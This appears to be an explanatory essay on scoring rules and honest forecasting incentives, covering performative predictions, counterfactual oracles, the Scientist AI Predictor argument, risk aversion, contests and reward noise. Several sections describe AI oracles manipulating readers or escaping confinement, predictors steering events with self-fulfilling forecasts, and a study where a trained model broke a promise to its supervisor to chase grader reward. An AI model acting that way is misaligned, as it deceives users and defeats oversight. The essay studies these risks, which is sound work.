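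A prediction that affects what it predicts is usually called "performative". In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) allowed any form of influence. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, there is some pattern of influence under which the only accurate report does not earn the highest expected score. If the pattern is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth ones, the probability that an accurate report strictly between 0 and 100% earns the highest expected score is zero.

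They also bounded the error. The convex curve G from the last section is useful here, because S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) is simply its slope. At a best report between 0 and 100%,

r − p(r) = p′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r)

where G″ is the curvature. A steep curve makes one outcome much more lucrative than the other, which encourages manipulation, while a strongly curved one makes inaccuracy expensive. For a yes/no event and the Brier score, the error is at most half the maximum slope of p(r). The analyst's error of 2.7 percentage points is the largest that the more exact version of the bound allows for her report.

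By the formula, the error shrinks as the curve's curvature increases relative to its slope. An exponential curve, G(r) = e^(Kr), has a slope-to-curvature ratio of 1/K everywhere, so the client can make the error as small as desired by choosing a large K. With K = 100, the analyst's best report is 60.25%, which makes the true probability 60.05%. Oesterheld and colleagues used this approach to prove that, for yes/no events with limited influence, some proper rule brings the report arbitrarily close to the true probability.

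Such a rule is hardly usable. With K = 100, a small misreport near 67% lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much as the same misreport near 50%, so a model trained on it would have little incentive to be accurate near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every rule with this kind of accuracy guarantee, the penalties for misreporting differ exponentially. With three or more outcomes, some error must remain under any rule, and for weak influence it shrinks no faster than in proportion to the influence.

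They also simulated 948 random patterns of influence over five possible outcomes, using the Brier score. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Forecasts could have a great deal of influence in these toy worlds, so we can't infer much from this figure about how far a real forecaster would stray.

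### Accurate forecasts can still steer

When a forecast can affect the event, more than one forecast may be accurate. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% have the same expected reward, and both beat 60%. Under the exponential rule, 90% has the highest expected reward. The exponential rule, which nearly guarantees accuracy, would therefore reward the AI for making a run likely when an equally accurate forecast would have made it unlikely.

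Whether a model learns to exploit its influence also depends on how people train it. Suppose a developer fits a model to last week's outcomes, publishes its forecast, and refits it to the outcomes that follow. If the first forecast in the analyst's example is 50%, the true probability is 58%, so the next forecast is 58%, then 59.6%, then 59.9%, settling at 60%. Each refit treats the outcomes as fixed, so the influence term never appears. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to accurate reports. In the bank run example, the forecasts would settle at 10% if the first was below 60% and at 90% if it was above.

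A policy gradient behaves differently if the developer publishes the sampled reports before the event. It makes reports that received higher rewards more likely, including those that did so by changing the outcome, so it pushes the model towards reporting 63.3%.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

One remedy is to ask a different question. When forecasts of Covid-19 cases affect policy, a government can ask for two numbers, one for cases if it imposes social distancing and one for cases if it doesn't. Boeken and colleagues show when this works. Let A be the condition (here, the policy) and Y the outcome. They need

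P(Y | A, do(forecast)) = P(Y | A)

so that once we know the policy, the forecast makes no further difference to the number of cases. This holds if the forecast affects cases only through the policy, and no hidden factor affects both the policy and the cases. It fails if an alarming forecast also frightens people into staying at home. Given only a diagram of what can cause what, they prove that an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition separates the forecast from the outcome in this way.

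Even then, an ordinary proper rule may not reward honesty. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that applies to a manager choosing between two advertising campaigns. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%, and the manager picks whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the manager runs the first campaign, and the forecaster's expected Brier reward is −0.25. If she says 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the manager runs the worse campaign. Her forecast for that campaign is exactly right, her expected reward rises to −0.19, and nobody tests the false 20%. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how the forecast affects the decision, no ordinary scoring rule with varying rewards works in every case.

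The first of their two solutions is to give the forecaster a stake in the decision, similar to McCarthy's suggestion of selling the weatherman the client's business. If success is worth 1 to the manager, he can pay her 1 for a success plus a small proper score for accuracy. If the accuracy payment is 0.2 times one minus the Brier loss, she earns 0.65 on average by being honest and 0.41 by telling the lie. For this to work, the manager must always pick the option she rates highest, and the options must differ in value by more than the maximum accuracy payment.

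The second solution is to pay only for accuracy, not for how predictable the event was. In both the analyst's case and the manager's, the forecaster gains by reducing the uncertainty part of her expected loss, p(1 − p). If the client observes at least two outcomes under each condition, he can estimate the inaccuracy part, (r − p)², separately by comparing her forecast with their frequency and correcting for sampling noise. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering the manager to the second campaign, but she also loses nothing by it unless he sometimes runs the campaign she rated lower.

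Boeken and colleagues also cite Hudson's proposal to have several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. All of these remedies require the client to know something about how forecasts and decisions interact, knowledge that a client who forecasts rain doesn't need.

### Choosing events beyond the forecast's reach

Asking about events that the forecast can't affect is often simpler. Questions that have already resolved are the safest, since p′(r) is exactly zero for them. A developer who trains a model on them still has to protect the answers from leaks and tampering.

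Future events can also qualify if they are large compared with the forecast's audience. One person's private forecast of a national election has no measurable effect on it. By the Brier bound, if moving the report from 0 to 100% would shift the probability linearly by one percentage point, the report with the best expected score is at most half a point from the truth. A short horizon helps too. Boeken and colleagues mention a group that forecast Covid-19 figures only a short way ahead, so that policy changes would have little time to affect them.

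If a million people ask the same model about the same bank, the model's answer could affect the bank much more than any single analyst's, even if each user thinks of it as private advice.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

If publishing a forecast would affect the event, the predictor can be rewarded only when nobody reads its forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this method for "oracles", which are AIs that only answer questions, and calls the design a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke were worried that a very capable oracle might choose its answers to manipulate its readers, perhaps into releasing it from confinement.

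After the oracle answers, a random device decides whether to hide the answer. Most of the time it doesn't. The operators then shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read what it wrote. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone, in what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and pays a proper score. The reward is

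R = I × S(r, y)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read earns nothing, so persuading them earns nothing either. An answer that nobody reads can't affect the event through its readers. The oracle does best by reporting the probability of the event given that nobody reads its report, and for that event the no-influence condition holds.

The method works only if the automatic system can determine the outcome and the oracle cannot tamper with it. If the operators ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must be willing to test the treatment when the answer is erased. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict what would happen after people read the second oracle's forecast. Learning is also slow. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the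 other ninety-nine provide no training signal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If investors read it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly for the cases where nobody read the forecast, but its error persisted when investors did. For example, if a company would make 6 with the forecast unread, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but the company makes 7.8 once investors have read it.

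Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the forecast knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the forecast describes a situation she isn't in. This is a sound objection to the oracle's usefulness, but it doesn't affect the oracle's incentives, and it matters little when the forecast has little influence.

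Heitzig's own solution is to ask what will happen once somebody has read the answer, and to accept a range as the answer. Suppose a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if the oracle gave them, because investors will read the forecast too and respond to it. An oracle that picks one of these partly decides the company's future, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use that freedom. The oracle should instead report the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct however the reader narrows it down.

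In the simplest case, the set is an interval. One end is the probability of success if the oracle says nothing, and the other is the self-fulfilling forecast reached by starting from that probability and asking repeatedly. If these are 40% and 10%, the founder's answer is "10% to 40%". This simple case requires that higher forecasts never make success less likely, and that people never react more extremely to a range than they would to the single numbers in it. The founder gets a vaguer answer, but the oracle no longer has a choice of answers. If the forecast has no influence, the set shrinks to the usual single probability.

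Another approach, described in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is to ask a model how probable an event would be if the published forecast were q, for various values of q. In the analyst's case, the correct answers would be 58% for a published forecast of 50%, 60% for 60% and 62% for 70%. A separate program can then publish 60%, since the event would then have a 60% probability. The model isn't rewarded for the choice of q, so it has no incentive to favour one value. But a trainer can observe the outcome only for the forecast that was published, and the paper describes getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions as an open problem.

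### Does a predictor trained this way stay harmless?

If a model is rewarded only for predicting events it cannot influence, the influence term is zero on every training question, so no answer gets a higher reward because of its effect on the world. Some researchers hope that this could make even a very capable predictor safe.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of the argument. It concerns Scientist AI, a system under development at LawZero, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. The system's central component, the Predictor, estimates probabilities from a fixed set of data. No part of its training may reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. This rule also forbids choosing between finished versions by how well their published forecasts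 turned out, since that could favour a version that had made its forecasts come true. The Predictor may forecast the consequences of its own answers, but those consequences can't feed back into the training run that produced it.

The difficulty arises after training, when a model's forecasts can affect the event. Consider two models trained on past share prices. One reports the probability that the evidence supports. The other reports whatever has the highest expected score, taking into account any effect the report would have on the event. On past events, the two always give the same answer and get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one. If someone then gives them the analyst's job, the first tries to report the accurate 60%, while the second reports 63.3%, or 100% if the influence is stronger.

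The counterfactual oracle has an advantage here because its operators keep using the same reward scheme. Even a model that pursues reward gains nothing by influencing its readers, as long as the operators reward only unread answers. But this doesn't help if the model has acquired some other goal.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They have in mind serious harms that would take many coordinated wrong answers. The system also has a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor itself estimates that releasing it would make the harm too much more likely. A dangerous Predictor would have to keep underestimating the harm in just the right places. Their main theorem is

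probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Among randomly initialised Predictors with roughly the same training loss, some share is dangerous, and R is the largest such share at any level of loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share at any level. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. According to the paper, nobody can compute either directly.

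Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because coordinated errors are rare. They imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They present this number as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so tiny almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent. A single flaw in a neural network that lowers every estimate of harm would produce all 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues can answer that such a broad flaw would raise the training loss, because they require training to include questions about harm. That answer is much less reassuring for a flaw that appears only in situations unlike those in training.

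The case for a small C is that training contains no signal towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. The no-influence condition helps most here, because training on the consequences of published answers would create such a signal. Excluding those consequences removes the most obvious way to get a manipulative predictor. But it doesn't provide a signal against manipulation, and nobody has yet measured how often training favours dangerous Predictors by accident.

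A Predictor could also steer an event using only accurate forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe a point that moves left or right along a line, where the chance of moving right equals the Predictor's forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so the Predictor could steer the point to a chosen spot by forecasting 75% whenever the point is to the left of it and 25% whenever it is to the right. They propose a stricter symmetry requirement under which a Predictor can't favour one of two mirror-image futures. They note that this rules out steering to a spot on one side of the line but not to the middle.

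LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion is important because predictions can easily become actions. For example, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone connects it to a board and has it always play its top-rated move. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

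The argument also applies less well to today's forecasting models, even though a Brier reward on last year's questions satisfies the ban on rewarding consequences. Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor from a random start instead of from an existing language model, using data that records "this source claimed X" instead of treating X as a fact. This is partly so that it doesn't learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote the text. Developers of forecasting models usually start with a language model already trained on ordinary human writing. Never rewarding influence gives such a model no new reason to seek it, but doesn't remove any tendency to seek it that the model already had.

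## What must the forecaster want for honesty to be its best choice?

The proof that honesty is best assumes that the forecaster wants only to maximize their expected score. Real people also care about risk, the outcome itself and beating their rivals. Any of these concerns can make a dishonest report the better choice, even when the forecaster cannot influence the outcome.

### Risk aversion

The farmer's menu of tickets turns the Brier score into dollars. For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%, the 70% ticket pays the most on average. But it pays $91 on a wet day and only $51 on a dry one, and someone who dislikes risk might give up a little money on average for a smaller gap.

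Economists describe such a person with a utility function u, which gives the value she puts on each amount of money. If u is the square root, the first $25 is worth 5 units to her, while going from $75 to $100 is worth only about 1.3. She picks the ticket with the highest expected utility:

| Ticket | Pays if it rains | Pays if it stays dry | Average payment | Sure payment she likes equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
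| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |
| 65% | $87.75 | $57.75 | $78.75 | $78.09 |
| 70% | $91.00 | $51.00 | $79.00 | $77.79 |

Her best report is about 65%. It earns her 25 cents less on average than an honest report would, but it narrows the gap between the two payments from $40 to $30.

Setting the slope of her expected utility to zero gives the general condition for her best report:

r / (1 − r) = [p / (1 − p)] × [u′(payment if it rains) / u′(payment if it stays dry)]

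Here u′ is the value to her of one more dollar. An extra dollar is worth about a fifth less to her on a wet day, when she already has $88, than on a dry day, when she has $57. So she behaves like the forecaster whose client weighted the score by the outcome, except that the weights come from her own preferences.

Greater risk aversion pulls the report closer to 50%, where the payment is $75 in any weather. A taste for risk pushes the report away from 50%. If the forecaster valued each payment at its square, she would report 100% when she believed 70%. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy showed both patterns for particular utility functions in 1970.

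The size of the distortion depends on how much the payment matters to her. If she has $10,000 in the bank and her utility is the square root of her total wealth, her best report is 69.96%. A client can therefore reduce the distortion by paying less, although a small payment also gives her less reason to study the charts.

### Paying in lottery tickets

A neater remedy is to pay her in chances of winning a prize. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, describe a procedure that works like this for the rain forecast:

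1. The forecaster reports r, and the farmer waits to see whether it rains.
2. The farmer draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If her Brier loss, (r − y)², is below that number, she wins $100. Otherwise she gets nothing.

If she says 70% and it rains, her loss is 0.09, so she wins 91% of the time. If it stays dry, she wins 51% of the time. These are the same figures as on the old ticket, but in percentages instead of dollars.

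The shape of her utility function no longer matters, because she can end the day with only two amounts of money:

expected utility = u(0) + (chance of winning) × [u(100) − u(0)]

Whatever u is, she does best by maximizing her chance of winning, which is 1 minus her expected Brier loss. An honest report gives her a 79% chance, and any other report gives her a lower one. She only has to prefer $100 to nothing, and the draw must not depend on her report or the weather. The same method works with other loss functions, provided the loss can't exceed the largest number the farmer might draw.

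Hossain and Okui tested the rule on participants who knew the true probability of an event. Participants reported probabilities closer to the true one than under the ordinary Brier payment. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in their paper *Replication*, found the same result when each participant faced only one of the two rules.

### Do people then report honestly?

Doing better than the ordinary Brier payment is a modest achievement if people still misreport often. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) measured how often people misreport. The researchers told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, say 3 in 10, and then asked them to report that same chance. They rewarded the answers using a lottery-ticket rule with an $8 prize, and told the students in the instructions that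 an accurate report gave the best chance of winning.

One group also saw on screen how likely each possible report was to win if the urn was red and if it was blue. In that group, 41.5% of the reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see these numbers. The gap was largest when the true chance was away from 50%. There, 52.8% of reports were false with the numbers and 20.3% without them, mostly because more students moved their answers towards 50%. A third group started without the numbers but learned its chances of winning after each round. Its share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

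The students seem to have misreported because they overlooked how likely each urn was when they compared their chances of winning. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80% wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. That looks better to anyone who forgets that blue is unlikely, and it lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, a loss worth 8 cents. One student kept choosing 50%, which wins 75% of the time with either urn, and called this "my best chance of making the most money". A calculator that combined the two chances reduced false reports to 32.5%, still well above the rate when students saw no numbers. Risk aversion doesn't explain the false reports, because the lottery removes its effect in theory and the students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

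Danz and colleagues also removed the forecasting question and let people choose directly among the pairs of lotteries. When red had a 20% chance, about half chose a pair too close to the centre. These errors can change a study's conclusions. In a rerun of a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women of equal performance when nobody saw the numbers, but the gap was only 4 points, and not statistically significant, when participants saw them.

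Healy and Kagel, however, had participants answer in teams and found very little misreporting on easy questions, with or without the numbers. They also found that the Pittsburgh result is sensitive to the design of the interface, and that most people told the truth even under a rule that didn't reward it. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which elaborate payment rules didn't always produce better data than simply asking. These results suggest that much of the honesty comes from people's willingness to answer the question, and that an experimenter can reduce that honesty by displaying the payoffs in a way that encourages hedging.

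### A stake in the rain

Now suppose the forecaster owns an umbrella stall that earns her $100 whenever it rains. If she values money linearly, the stall doesn't affect her report, because it adds 0.7 × $100 = $70 to her expected income whichever ticket she holds, as a bonus for rain from the farmer would.

If she is risk-averse, she can use the forecast as insurance. The stall makes her richer on wet days, so an extra dollar is worth more to her on dry ones, and she can move money to dry days by lowering her report. With square-root utility and no other wealth, her best report falls from 65% to about 58%. If the stall earns $1,000 on wet days, her best report falls to about 40%, and the farmer would conclude that rain is less likely than not.

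A stake in dry weather pushes her the other way. If she sells ice cream and earns $100 on dry days, her best report is about 74%. If she earned $40 instead, her best report would happen to be the honest one, because it would leave her with $91 whether the day was wet or dry.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) shows that lottery tickets produce honest reports from a risk-averse forecaster only if she has no other stake in the event. With the umbrella stall, tickets can distort her report more than cash does. Winning the $100 prize is worth 10 units of utility to her on a dry day, when she would otherwise have nothing, but only about 4.1 on a wet day, when the stall has already earned her $100. Her best report is then about 49%, compared with 58% when the farmer pays in cash.

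Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation and cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can overcome it unless the client knows the forecaster's utility function. The problem hardly arises in a laboratory, where subjects have no outside stake in events such as the colour of an urn, but elsewhere the people who know most about an event often stand to gain or lose money from it.

A stake in the report itself is worse, because it gives even a forecaster who values money linearly a reason to misreport. Suppose an umbrella maker secretly pays her 20 cents for every percentage point in her published forecast. If she believes 70% but reports 80%, she earns an extra $2 from the umbrella maker and loses $1 on average from the farmer. Her best report is 80%, and for any belief up to 90%, her best report is 10 points higher than what she believes.

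### When only the winner gets a prize

Many forecasters compete for a prize instead of earning a payment for each score. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world politics, gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. A contestant who wants such a prize should maximize her chance of finishing at the top, and her average score matters only as far as it raises that chance.

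*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, another believes it has a 90% chance, and whoever scores better wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%. This lowers her expected score, but the prize depends only on whose score is better. Her rival can reason the same way, so both have a motive to report closer to 100%.

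Contestants do think like this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, to predict US college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for a forecaster who cares only about winning a contest, if the contest picks its winner without using chance. When the event is yes/no and the rival forecasts are fixed, her report can lead to only four results: she wins whether or not the event happens, she loses either way, she wins only if it happens, or she wins only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports, so many of them must lead to the same result, and she has no reason to prefer an honest report to others with the same result.

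Their solution is to choose the winner by a weighted lottery. With n contestants, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. These probabilities always add up to 1. A contestant can't change the other scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score. Attitudes to risk don't matter either, since there is only one prize to win or lose. In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 95%.

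The drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. With n contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no contest that makes honesty the best choice can favour the better forecaster more strongly than this one does.

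With many events, the organizer can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty as the number of independent events grows, but slowly. If one of two forecasters has an average Brier score 0.02 better than the other's, she wins 51% of the lotteries on average and needs about 6,800 events for a 95% chance of the prize. Honesty also requires that contestants treat the events as unrelated, but some events are related, such as the results of one election in different states.

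Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the organizer. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But they point out that better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

### What takes the place of wants in a trained model?

A language model's training procedure plays part of the role that wants play in a person, because it makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. It also determines the model's attitude to risk. If the procedure maximizes the average Brier reward, 1 − (r − y)², it favours a report of 70% when the right answer is 70%. If a developer trained the model on the square root of that reward instead, the procedure would favour 65%.

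A developer can also create a contest by accident. Suppose the program rewards only the best of the three rollouts described earlier, which reported 50%, 70% and 90%. The 70% report never wins, whatever the weather turns out to be, even if 70% is the true probability.

The training program compares reports with outcomes and never observes the model's beliefs. If the model can't tell certain questions apart, and the event happens in 70% of them, then reporting 70% for all of them earns the highest average reward. Strict propriety therefore determines which policy earns the most reward on average, but not whether training will find that policy or what goes on inside a model that follows it.

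If a meteorologist fits a simple statistical formula to old weather records by minimizing the Brier loss, it may give accurate rain probabilities, but nobody thinks the formula wants a good score. A language model might work in much the same way, by estimating probabilities from evidence, or it might have learned to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. The two kinds of model would get the same scores on events they can't influence, like the two share-price models in the last section.

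Researchers can separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs guide its behaviour. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

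The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%. So a model's honesty can depend on what it has learned about what its grader rewards, and in this run the dependence grew with training.

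A reward-seeking forecaster would report 70% as long as it expected a proper rule to determine its score. If it came to believe that its grader preferred confident answers, it might report 90%, even if the evidence about the weather hadn't changed. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks, so we can't infer from their results how often training on forecasting questions produces a reward-seeking model. Reward-seeking is also not the only alternative to estimating probabilities from evidence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

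## How much of the reward is luck, and can a model still learn from it?

Honest forecasts earn the highest reward only on average, so a language model in training often gets a high reward for a bad forecast and a low reward for a good one. It can learn to forecast well only if it trains on enough questions for the luck to average out.

### Two principles for judging people

Emory Goizueta's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior* explains the controllability principle in management accounting, which holds that managers should answer only for results they directly control. This principle seems to forbid basing a forecaster's pay on the weather. Supporters argue that other measures demotivate managers and cause stress. In a survey of 432 managers, less controllable measures did create stress, but they also led managers to interpret their roles more flexibly and to work with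 colleagues on problems they couldn't solve alone.

Economists use a different test, the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Shavell each published in 1979. It holds that an employer should add a measure to a contract if and only if the measure carries extra information about what the employee did. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) gives an example from insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much damage a burglar does once inside. She should then pay a fixed deductible after a break-in, because the break-in is evidence about her precautions. The insurer should pay for all the damage beyond that, because the amount of damage gives no further evidence about her precautions.

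If x is the existing measure, y the new one and e the employee's effort, then y adds nothing exactly when

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

which means that, for an employer who already knows x, each value of y is equally likely whatever the employee did.

Now let x be a forecaster's report and y the weather, in a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster studies the charts, which justify a forecast of 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest. Another tosses a coin to choose between 80% and 20%. Both give each forecast equally often and face the same weather, so the farmer can tell them apart only by comparing their reports with the weather. It rains on 80% of the days when the first forecaster says 80%, but on only 50% of the days when the coin tosser does. Rain after an 80% forecast is therefore 1.6 times as likely if the forecaster studied the charts, while a dry day is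 only 0.4 times as likely. In Holmström's model, the best contract pays more when this ratio is above one and less when it is below. The weather passes the test because it is evidence about the quality of the report, even though neither forecaster can influence it.

One wet day is only weak evidence that the forecaster studied, though. Even eight wet days after ten 80% forecasts are only about seven times as likely with the studious forecaster as with the coin tosser.

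Holmström reconciles the two principles by reading controllability as advice to pay people on the most informative measure available. That measure can include things they don't control, such as their colleagues' results, if those help measure luck that everyone shared. A farmer who subtracts another forecaster's score for the same day applies this idea, since an unpredictable day lowers both scores.

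In Holmström's model, employees dislike risk, so they want higher pay when luck affects what they earn. But reducing luck can also reduce effort. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau and Edmans, 2013) shows that an employee who earns a bonus only above a very high bar may need both effort and luck to reach it, so with less luck she has less reason to try. A model in training needs no extra pay for bearing risk, but it needs more questions to learn from a noisier reward.

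### Three parts of the loss

Whatever probability a forecaster reports, her expected Brier loss includes p(1 − p), the part due to her uncertainty. But looking at more charts might have reduced some of that uncertainty. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this avoidable part from the rest. Its method, AlphaBet, trains a language model to search the news and then forecast an event, so the reward has to teach both skills.

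Let q be the probability supported by all the evidence available on the day. Let p be the probability supported by the evidence the forecaster actually gathered, which is her belief if she has reasoned correctly, and let r be her report. Averaged over many questions,

expected loss = q(1 − q) + (q − p)² + (p − r)²

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty that remains after considering all the available evidence. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for evidence the forecaster failed to gather. The term (p − r)² is the penalty for misreporting, whether she deliberately misstated her forecast or drew the wrong conclusion from what she had read.

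Suppose a satellite image would move the probability of rain to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chance. The forecaster doesn't look at it, so her evidence supports 0.5, and she then says 0.6. Her expected loss is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. We can check this directly. It rains half the time, and her loss is 0.16 when it rains and 0.36 when it doesn't, which also averages 0.26. Here is how she would do with other habits:

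| What she does | Unavoidable uncertainty | Missing evidence | Misreporting | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, reports 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Looks, reports 90% or 10% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Doesn't look, reports 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Doesn't look, reports 60% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The three parts add up because her forecast of 0.5 is the average of the 0.8 and 0.2 that she can't tell apart. Her overestimates and underestimates cancel, leaving only the squared terms.

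The proof by Ye and colleagues needs two conditions that rule out leakage. The forecaster's evidence must contain nothing about the outcome beyond what was available on the day, and her report must contain nothing about it beyond her evidence. If she had seen tomorrow's newspaper, she could get below the otherwise unavoidable 0.16. The proof also assumes the no-influence condition, that the questions, the available evidence and the outcomes don't depend on the forecaster. The share-price analyst can make a fall more predictable by exaggerating, and so could reduce even the part that is otherwise unavoidable.

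Under these conditions no policy can change the average of q(1 − q), so maximizing the expected reward is the same as minimizing the sum of the other two parts. Ye and colleagues prove this for every strictly proper rule, with the rule's own divergence in place of the squared gaps. A higher reward doesn't guarantee that both gaps shrank, since a model might search better and report worse. The trainer sees only the total loss, and only for the one outcome that occurred on each question. To estimate the two gaps separately, Ye and colleagues had several models forecast from the same frozen sets of articles.

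### How long it takes to tell good forecasts from bad

If the true probability of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who says 90% outscores an honest one who says 70% on every rainy day, which is 70% of the time. The overconfident forecaster scores 0.08 more on each rainy day and 0.32 less on each dry one, so she scores 0.04 less per day on average. Over ten days, she still has the higher total 15% of the time and ties 23% of the time.

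Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. If the true probability of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by 0.07 when it rains and loses by 0.13 when it doesn't, for an average advantage of 0.01. The difference on each question has a standard deviation of 0.092, about nine times the advantage. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.092/√n. The expected advantage reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after about 320 questions. Even then, the better forecaster has only about a 50% chance of passing the test, because the observed advantage falls short of the expected one about half the time. An 80% chance of passing ("80% power") requires about 660 questions.

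The number of questions grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two reports:

| Report compared with an accurate 70% | Average advantage of 70% | Questions for 1.96 standard errors | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 90% | 0.04 | 80 | 160 |
| 60% or 80% | 0.01 | 320 | 660 |
| 65% or 75% | 0.0025 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 69% or 71% | 0.0001 | 32,000 | 66,000 |

A forecaster's failure to look at evidence is much easier to detect than a small error in her probabilities. In the satellite example, a forecaster who looks at the image and reports honestly scores 0.10 better on average than one who doesn't look and says 60%. That difference reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 26 questions. If the second forecaster still doesn't look but corrects her report to 50%, her improvement takes about 380 questions to reach the same threshold. We should therefore expect outcome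 rewards to teach a model to find decisive evidence well before they teach it to fine-tune its probabilities.

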